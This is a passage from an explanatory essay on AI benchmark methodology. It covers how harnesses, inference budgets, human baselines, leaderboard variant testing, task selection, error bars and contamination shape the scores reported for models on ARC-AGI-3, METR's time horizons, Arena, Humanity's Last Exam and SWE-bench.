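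OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gave only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. Both changes are examples of elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. A model that can do a task may still fail if the evaluator sets it up badly, so a failure is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success.

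Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his view that general-purpose settings are fair if the developer didn't build them for ARC-AGI-3 and they are available to all API users. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as the evaluator reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and says that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal interface, which doesn't depend on any provider's special features. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own provider designed for it. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI, a system that learns any skill as efficiently as a human can, should be able to pass under the Standard conditions.

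The choice of question can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December scores for both harnesses but omits Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. This is presumably its adapter score, since it is well above the best Standard result.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
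|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **81.2%** | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | **100%** |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points in one column and trails it by 2 in the other. Gemini is 31 points behind Fable in the Standard harness and almost level with it in the adapter. The single-score table doesn't show how far apart the three models are when they have to manage their own notes.

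### When the harness does the work

Constantin (2026) states a stronger conclusion in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness can certainly achieve a score by itself, and a data extraction benchmark shows how.

In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records from a simulated server and submit a clean copy. The server sometimes fails, sends some records twice and mixes in rows of totals. The agent should retry after a failure, fetch every page, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. But the benchmark's original harness did all of this automatically. The model only filled in a template with details such as the query to run. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8.

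In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on one of the tasks, five times each. In the original harness, all seven submitted byte-identical files. They then used a slim harness, which left every decision to the model.

They also found that the original grader never compared submissions with the true records. It checked the format and compared the submission with the agent's own report of what it had done, so an invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. They replaced this grader with the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of the true records that the agent submitted. If there are 100 true records and an agent submits 80 of them along with 20 duplicates, P and R are both 0.8, and so is F1.

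| Harness | Model | Original grader | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Slim | Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Slim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Slim | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Slim | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| Slim | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Slim | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Slim | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Switching to F1 grading alone doesn't help, because the files are identical. Switching to the slim harness alone produces different scores for the models, but the scores are misleading. Llama, for example, gets 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. Both changes are needed to show which models can do the task.

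Zhang and colleagues derive a condition for crediting a score to the model. The decisions that the benchmark claims to measure (D_claimed) must all be among those that the harness leaves to the model (D_model), written D_claimed ⊆ D_model. If the condition fails, the evaluator can either hand the missing decisions back to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

A harness has to leave models a decision to make if it is to separate them, but that isn't sufficient, because the models also have to choose differently. In an intermediate harness that Zhang and colleagues ran, the models could choose only whether to retry or skip after a failure. They never skipped in 120 attempts, so more attempts couldn't have separated them on that choice.

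Llama fetched about 83% of the records when the harness wrote the final file, but submitted nothing usable when it had to write the file itself. Its zero with the slim harness therefore reflects both poor judgement and trouble writing the file. The table also covers only one task on one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tried the four harnesses that come with tau-bench and found that the same model's score varied by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to change the order of the models. However, with 15 tasks per combination, those differences weren't statistically significant.

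By this condition, Constantin's headline goes too far. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that Astra has already done, but it does none of these tasks for the model. It does partly take over deciding what to remember. If the benchmark is also supposed to test that, the 99.9% score is partly due to OpenAI's engineering. If not, the Standard harness handicaps the model in a way that has little to do with the abilities being tested.

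A harness can also contain a strategy that people worked out for a particular game. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize had kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness.

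Tools are a less clear case. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra itself decided to write a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. But the people who took the test had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results as those of the model and its tools combined.

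Some entries to ARC Prize's public competition are better described as systems than as models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model is compressed to fit on one graphics card, runs inside the agent software Codex, and records confirmed and rejected rules in files that it can consult later. One submission switches to a different set of weights after six hours. The best submission scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to the combination of components rather than to any one of them.

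### How much the subject may spend

Even with a fixed model and harness, the score depends on the inference budget, which is the amount of text, time or money the subject may use. In 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, and a second configuration with 172 times as much compute scored 87.5%.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple harness, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The harness summarised old material when the conversation got long. It also let the model submit up to 999 answers, but stopped the model once it kept repeating itself. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it was shown whether each answer was right, and in the other five only that its answer had been saved.

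They counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, and recorded how many tokens the model had used by then. This gives a score for every budget up to the limit:

S(t) = the share of attempts that reached a correct answer within t tokens.

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Four attempts succeed, after 0.2, 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The model scores 80% with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, but only 40% with a budget of 1 million, because the two longer successes would be cut off and recorded as failures.

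The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget above the usual level or range. The last column instead gives the gain from allowing more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget | Gain from further answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 |
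| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 |

The two largest gains from a bigger budget varied a lot between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around each average, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the models might still do better with another harness.

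Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Additional attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic in programming, where people can often run tests to check an answer. Someone with a hard question in an expert field usually has no such check, so the higher score would overstate how useful the model is to them.

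The evaluator must also decide whether to use the budget for one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts produced at least one correct answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for a single long attempt with the same total budget. On FrontierMath the average difference was only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split.

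A small fixed budget can hide progress, because newer models tend to make better use of a large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the others. In a related set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do, even with this harness.

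### A common harness or a tailored one

A common harness makes models easier to compare. If ten models use the same tools, prompt and budget, the evaluator can rule out many explanations for a difference in score. A common harness is also easier for others to reproduce. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model may lead the evaluator to tune it to the test, and makes direct comparisons difficult. The model that received the most engineering work might score highest for that reason alone.

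Running every model in the same software, or harness, favors some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning handicaps them more than it would handicap a model that puts everything important in its visible notes. Scores from a shared harness therefore depend on how well each model suits the harness as well as how good it is at the task. These scores are still useful to someone who plans to run different models in similar software, but they don't show what each model can do at its best.

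A tailored harness gives a fairer view of best performance. It's also closer to how people use the models, since developers build their products around each model's strengths. But the score now includes the developer's engineering, and two scores may differ because of that engineering. Chollet's conditions limit this problem by excluding anything a developer made for the test, but they don't remove it.

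The right subject depends on the decision that the score will inform:

| Question | Harness | Safeguards | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model should run in our own software? | that software, for every model | on | what we would pay per task |
| Which coding agent should we buy? | each product as sold | on | what the product allows |
| Could this model help a well-funded attacker? | the best one available for this model | off | raised until the score levels off |
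| How much have models improved in a year? | the same for old and new models | the same for both | the same wide range for both |

The second and third questions each call for a different tailored harness, because a product has to be fast and affordable, while an attacker can wait days and accept many failures. Testing only the product could make the model look safer than it is. For the last question, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, since testing at a single low budget may miss most of the improvement.

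## Which other models and people are included in the comparison?

Many scores depend on subjects other than the one being tested. "Human level" means the level of the particular people who took the test, and a model's place on a leaderboard depends on which other models are on it. Changing either group can change a model's score even if its behavior stays the same.

### The people behind METR's time horizons

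METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can handle, based on how long the task takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when they wrote, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

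METR paid people, whom it calls baseliners, to do the tasks so that it could measure how long they take. The main set had 97 tasks, mostly in software, lasting from a minute to about 30 hours. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the models but without AI tools, and METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

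METR set the task lengths using only the 286 successes among about 460 human attempts. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in 1 hour, another in 4, and the third gives up after 8. METR ignores the third and takes the geometric mean of the other two, √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 8 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three would be at least 3.2 hours. Longer task lengths give every model a longer horizon, so leaving out the failures makes models look less capable.

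Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the human baseliners when failures were included. Taken literally, that puts skilled professionals only slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors explained that the paper had left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. METR encouraged baseliners to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and some gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. Unlike a model, a person who can earn a bonus elsewhere has a reason to abandon a slow task.

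This is a good reason not to treat 1.5 hours as the limit of what professionals can do. But some baseliners probably failed because they lacked the right expertise, and those failures are evidence of how hard the tasks are. Without them, a one-hour horizon shows only that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour when they succeed, not that it is as reliable as people on those tasks.

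*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for using the human baseliners' failures, since even imperfect data on human reliability may be a better standard than a fixed 50%. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate and the baseliners' success rate cross. The result is extremely sensitive to the choice of people, because when two success rates fall at nearly the same pace as tasks get longer, a small shift in one can move the crossing point enormously. In a discussion headed *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years, the author accepts that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as the baseliners on the longest tasks.

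Task times also depend on how well people know the work. METR took five real issues from its own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on them as the people who maintain the software. One issue, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The 93-minute figure makes it less surprising that the models failed at this issue in all 30 attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the models' results better overall. If the same ratios held for a whole task set, a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be 3 to 12 minutes based on maintainers' times.

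METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the 97 tasks, so it estimated their length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such estimate. METR based it mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor says that they reported honestly but distrusts estimates made under such an incentive. The bonuses for speed instead encourage shorter times.

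These problems affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If every task took twice as long as assumed, every model's horizon would be twice as long, but the horizons would still double about every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Errors that affect only long tasks are more serious, because those tasks determine the results of the newest models. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks had no baselines.

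### Giving people and models a fair test

METR published far more about its human participants than most evaluators do. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. Without knowing the time limit, a reader can't tell whether people scored 80% after a glance at each picture or ten minutes of study.

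*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, what resources they had and any difference between the human test and the model's test. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference. These details matter more when the human results are part of the scoring formula, as in ARC-AGI-3.

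Reporting a difference in conditions doesn't show whether it was fair. Psychologists who compare infants or animals with adult humans have long faced this problem, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that AI researchers should borrow their methods. Infants drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

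Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. His failure to learn it is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak is.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair": give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. For example, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually describe a picture however they like. If the classifier calls an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern a "chainlink fence", a fairer comparison might have people choose from the same list.

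Adapting the task has its own risks. In ARC puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. People see the colours, but models usually receive a number for each colour because they have done poorly with images. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture by Melanie Mitchell, describes how her group tested OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini on a simpler set of these puzzles. The group asked for the rule as well as the answer. When they got the answer right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. Gemini sometimes used arithmetic properties of the colour codes, which people looking at colours couldn't do.

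When the models received images instead of text, they sometimes stated the right rule but gave a wrong answer because they misjudged the size of the grid. Text therefore gave the models extra clues, and their answers on images did not show all of their reasoning ability. Choosing between a common and a tailored harness raises the same difficulty, except that here some of the subjects are people.

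Evaluators can also be unfair to models by overestimating how well people do. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "anthropofabulation" and complains that researchers examine machines' results much more sceptically than the human results they compare them with. Testing people under stated conditions and publishing their failures directly addresses this problem.

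### How many variants may a developer try?

Comparisons between models need rules about which models to include. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model on a scale similar to chess ratings. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires models on the leaderboard to be publicly available or due for release within two weeks. Developers may also test unreleased models anonymously, including several variants of the same model, and receive the scores privately.

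Private testing lets a developer try many variants and release the one that scored best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this using records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic labs.

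Choosing the best score gives an advantage even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is based on a sample of votes, so it is partly luck, and the variant with the highest score was usually lucky. If M variants have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s, the highest score will on average exceed the true score by s times the expected maximum of M standard normal variables. For ten variants, the expected maximum is about 1.54, so with a standard error of 10 points the highest score is on average about 15 points too high.

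| Equally good variants | Average overstatement, standard error 10 | Average overstatement, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The first few variants make most of the difference. Halving the standard error halves the overstatement, but takes about four times as many votes.

Testing several variants of a model and reporting only the highest score can reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer tests ten variants that each have a true score of 1,200, and another submits a single model with a true score of 1,210. If the standard error is 10, the first developer's highest-scoring variant will score about 1,215 on average, so it will tend to rank above the better model.

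Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. They then submitted two release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

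Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence that their rankings really differed. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because any gap between identical copies is noise, and a developer who can publish the higher of the two scores benefits from it.

Arena's stronger objection was about the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply apparently from Arena's team, argues that such results depend entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary. By the calculation above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than the sampling error in Singh and colleagues' test of identical copies. Arena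 estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which matches the bottom right of the table.

The rest of a larger gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. Arena accepts gains of this kind because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the developer releases the variant that it tested. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version separately. It now requires developers that want a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

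New votes can remove the advantage from luck. If selection makes a variant's score 15 points too high, and the variant then receives as many new votes as it already had, the combined score will be only about 7.5 points too high. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias at once. Arena instead marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived, so the problem is most serious around a release, when the score gets the most attention.

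Developers that enter more variants also collect more data. Singh and colleagues found that entering three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. To see whether such data helps, they trained versions of a small model with different proportions of Arena data. The version trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9% but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test.

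Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes. It also said that every developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The submission policy still favours developers with more variants to submit, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many variants a developer tested to get each score.

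### When the pool changes

A model's score can also change because other models join or leave the comparison. Suppose models X and Y each win half of their contests against each other. If they are the only two models, their scores are equal. Then model Z joins, and X beats it 80% of the time, while Y beats it only 50% of the time. X and Y are still evenly matched against each other, but if all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model, the method behind Arena's scores, puts X about 72 points ahead. If Y beat Z 80% of the time and X beat it only 50% of the time, Y would be ahead by the same amount.

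The method assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. That would rule out Z's results, because two models that are even with each other should do equally well against a third. Real models are good at different things, so their scores depend on their opponents. Arena adjusts its calculation for how often it shows each model, which corrects for uneven numbers of contests but doesn't determine which models should be in the pool.

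Removing models can also change how the remaining ones rank. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models on Arena had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They simulated four models, A to D, facing two types of prompt, with the second type becoming more common over time. B beat D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. When they removed D halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses. B and C ranked higher than they would have if D had stayed, and A ranked lower. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

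Item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of models from the same answers, has a related problem. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) defines an easy question as one that is easy "for the evaluated models". The zero point of the ability scale usually comes from the pool of models too. If 0 is the average of last year's models, a model that scores 1 may score 0 when the evaluator refits the scale with this year's stronger models, even though its answers are the same.

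Changing which models are compared can also change their order. A common version of the method gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. If the comparison adds a group of models that are good at chemistry but poor at everything else, chemistry questions will be worse at separating models that are strong overall from weak ones. Those questions will then get less weight, and a model that owed its position to chemistry may fall. The small number of models adds to the problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that human tests often have thousands of participants, while AI evaluations have many questions and few models, which usually makes the estimates unstable unless the evaluator adds further assumptions.

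One solution is to estimate the properties of the questions once and keep them fixed for later models, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does. New models then can't change older scores, but the scale still depends on which questions were difficult for the first group. METR avoids depending on other models by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans to complete. Adding a model doesn't change any other model's time horizon, but replacing METR's contractors with experienced maintainers could change all of them.

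## How are the tasks chosen, and what do they represent?

METR's time horizons depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the people who timed them. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The horizons of models released since 2023 appeared to double every 131 days instead of every 165. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a small extent to new testing software.

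A task set is usually a sample from a larger domain. The people who wrote the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond already know the answers, so a model's score is useful only if it indicates how the model would do on other questions.

Random selection is the best justification for generalizing from a sample of tasks to the whole domain. A company that wants to automate its customer service could test an AI on 200 randomly chosen emails from last year's 50,000, then calculate how far the result is likely to be from the result on all of them. Designers of public benchmarks can rarely sample this way, because no list exists of every graduate-level science question or every software bug. They have to argue instead that their tasks resemble the domain in the features that make tasks easy or hard. METR had no rigid criteria for which tasks to include, and updating its evaluation led it to conclude that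 it needs to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

Even a perfect sample of tasks may not measure the intended ability. If a mathematics test uses complicated English, a low score may be due to poor reading. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Where tasks come from

Some benchmarks take their tasks from real work. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, uses problems that programmers reported and fixed in open-source software. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems from 12 projects. More than half come from two projects, the web framework Django (850) and the mathematics library SymPy (386), and all 12 projects are written in Python. The score is therefore better evidence about maintaining well-known Python libraries than about software engineering in general.

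Experts can also write tasks specifically for an evaluation, which gives the evaluator more control. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. This makes them fair to people and models new to the project, but less like most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them much "cleaner" than real work, which often depends on earlier conversations and other people. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, so a time horizon probably overstates the length of ordinary office work that a model can handle.

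Designers can write a program that generates unlimited tasks, as Legg and Veness did with their random environments. This makes it easy to create questions that no model has seen, but they represent only what the program can produce. For example, a model that can multiply any pair of three-digit numbers may still be unable to set up a word problem. Many designers reuse older material instead. In a review described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, 38% of the benchmarks draw on existing benchmarks or exams.

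### Keeping the questions that models fail

Benchmark designers often keep only the tasks that current models can't do. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it also means the first scores are low regardless of the models' general ability.

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports, and another requires identifying the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, with prizes of up to $5,000 per question. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model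 might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers chose from those.

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are "partially by design".

The effect can be strong. Suppose a model answers a bank of 1,000 questions. It always gets 500 right, always gets 300 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time, so its average score is 60%. The designers test it once and keep only the questions it got wrong, which are the 300 it always gets wrong and about 100 of the ones it sometimes gets right. On a second attempt, it will get about 50 of these 400 right, or 12.5%.

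A second model that also averages 60%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 60% on the same 400 questions. Filtering can therefore disadvantage the models that the designers used as the filter. The real results don't clearly show this effect. Grok 2, which wasn't part of the filter, scored only 3.0%, so models of that generation probably failed many of the same questions.

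The filter also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, which raises the share of bad questions from 5% to 21%.

Human review can remove some of these, but the exam's reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of auditing and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, found that the key's answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions it examined closely.

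Disagreement doesn't always mean the key is wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew a crucial fact or an old paper that the others had missed. But if about 15% of the key's answers really are wrong, someone who knew every correct answer would score only about 85%. A score well above that would be a reason to suspect the model had learned the key's mistakes.

The questions were chosen because models did badly on them, so an early score of 3% didn't show how far a similar model was from an expert. Phan and colleagues also caution that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress, and that even a high score wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research.

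### How much of a score is luck

A model may score well partly because the sample happened to contain questions that suit it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as random draws from an infinite population of similar questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 75% on 198 questions, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/198) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 69% to 81%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,875 questions.

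Repeating the same questions reduces the standard error of a model's score less than adding new ones. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions the evaluator drew. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question four times cuts the standard error by about 29%, and even unlimited repetition would cut it by only about 42%.

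Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate errors suggest, because both models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. The standard error of the gap between models A and B is:

SE(gap) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B))

where r is the correlation between their results, question by question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead of 6.5 points over GPT-5.1 on GPQA Diamond is about 1.4 standard errors if r is 0. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls from 4.7 points to 3.3 and the lead becomes about two standard errors, which is much better evidence of a real difference. Evaluators can calculate r only if they have the results for each question, and many reports give only the totals.

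The standard error is larger when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong, so the questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for a real model when he treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. On MGSM, which has each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the same adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

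If questions come in equal groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 198 questions were really 66 groups of three:

| Correlation within a group | Standard error at 75% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 5.3 points |

In the last row, the second and third questions in each group add no information, so the test is only as precise as one with 66 questions. The same problem affects SWE-bench, where a model that knows Django well has an advantage on 850 problems.

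None of these formulas can detect a biased sample. If a designer removes every question that current models can answer, a larger test will only give a more precise estimate of how models do on the questions that remain.

### Questions the model has seen before

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. This can happen without any intent to cheat. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, and Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* points out that they are unlikely to clean all of it thoroughly.

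If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and would otherwise solve a share p of the questions, its score is c + (1 − c)p. A model that could solve 60% of the questions without memorisation would score 64% after memorising a tenth of the answers, and 68% after memorising a fifth.

Evaluators can check for contamination by keeping some questions private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private sets. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose. A model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on some of them. But evaluators can't detect small amounts of contamination with a small private set. With 200 private questions and a true score of 60%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

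Errors are also harder to find in private questions. Outside researchers could report the 16 faulty physics answer keys only because the questions were public. A private question also doesn't stay entirely private once an evaluator sends it to a company's servers. When METR tests open models, it looks for a host that agrees not to retain any data.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent developers from training for them. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, notes that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored, and that the topic of each was public. A developer that trained its models heavily on those topics could raise their time horizon, perhaps unintentionally, without seeing the tasks.

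### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

Faulty grading and contamination together ended the usefulness of SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of programming ability.

Each problem in the original SWE-bench gives the model a reported bug or request and the code as it was before programmers dealt with it. The model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model hasn't seen. Some of these check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The changed code has to pass them all.

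The project's own programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. Some tests rejected other correct fixes, and many problem descriptions left out details that the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI kept 500 of them and released these in August as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon reported scores on it whenever they released a model.

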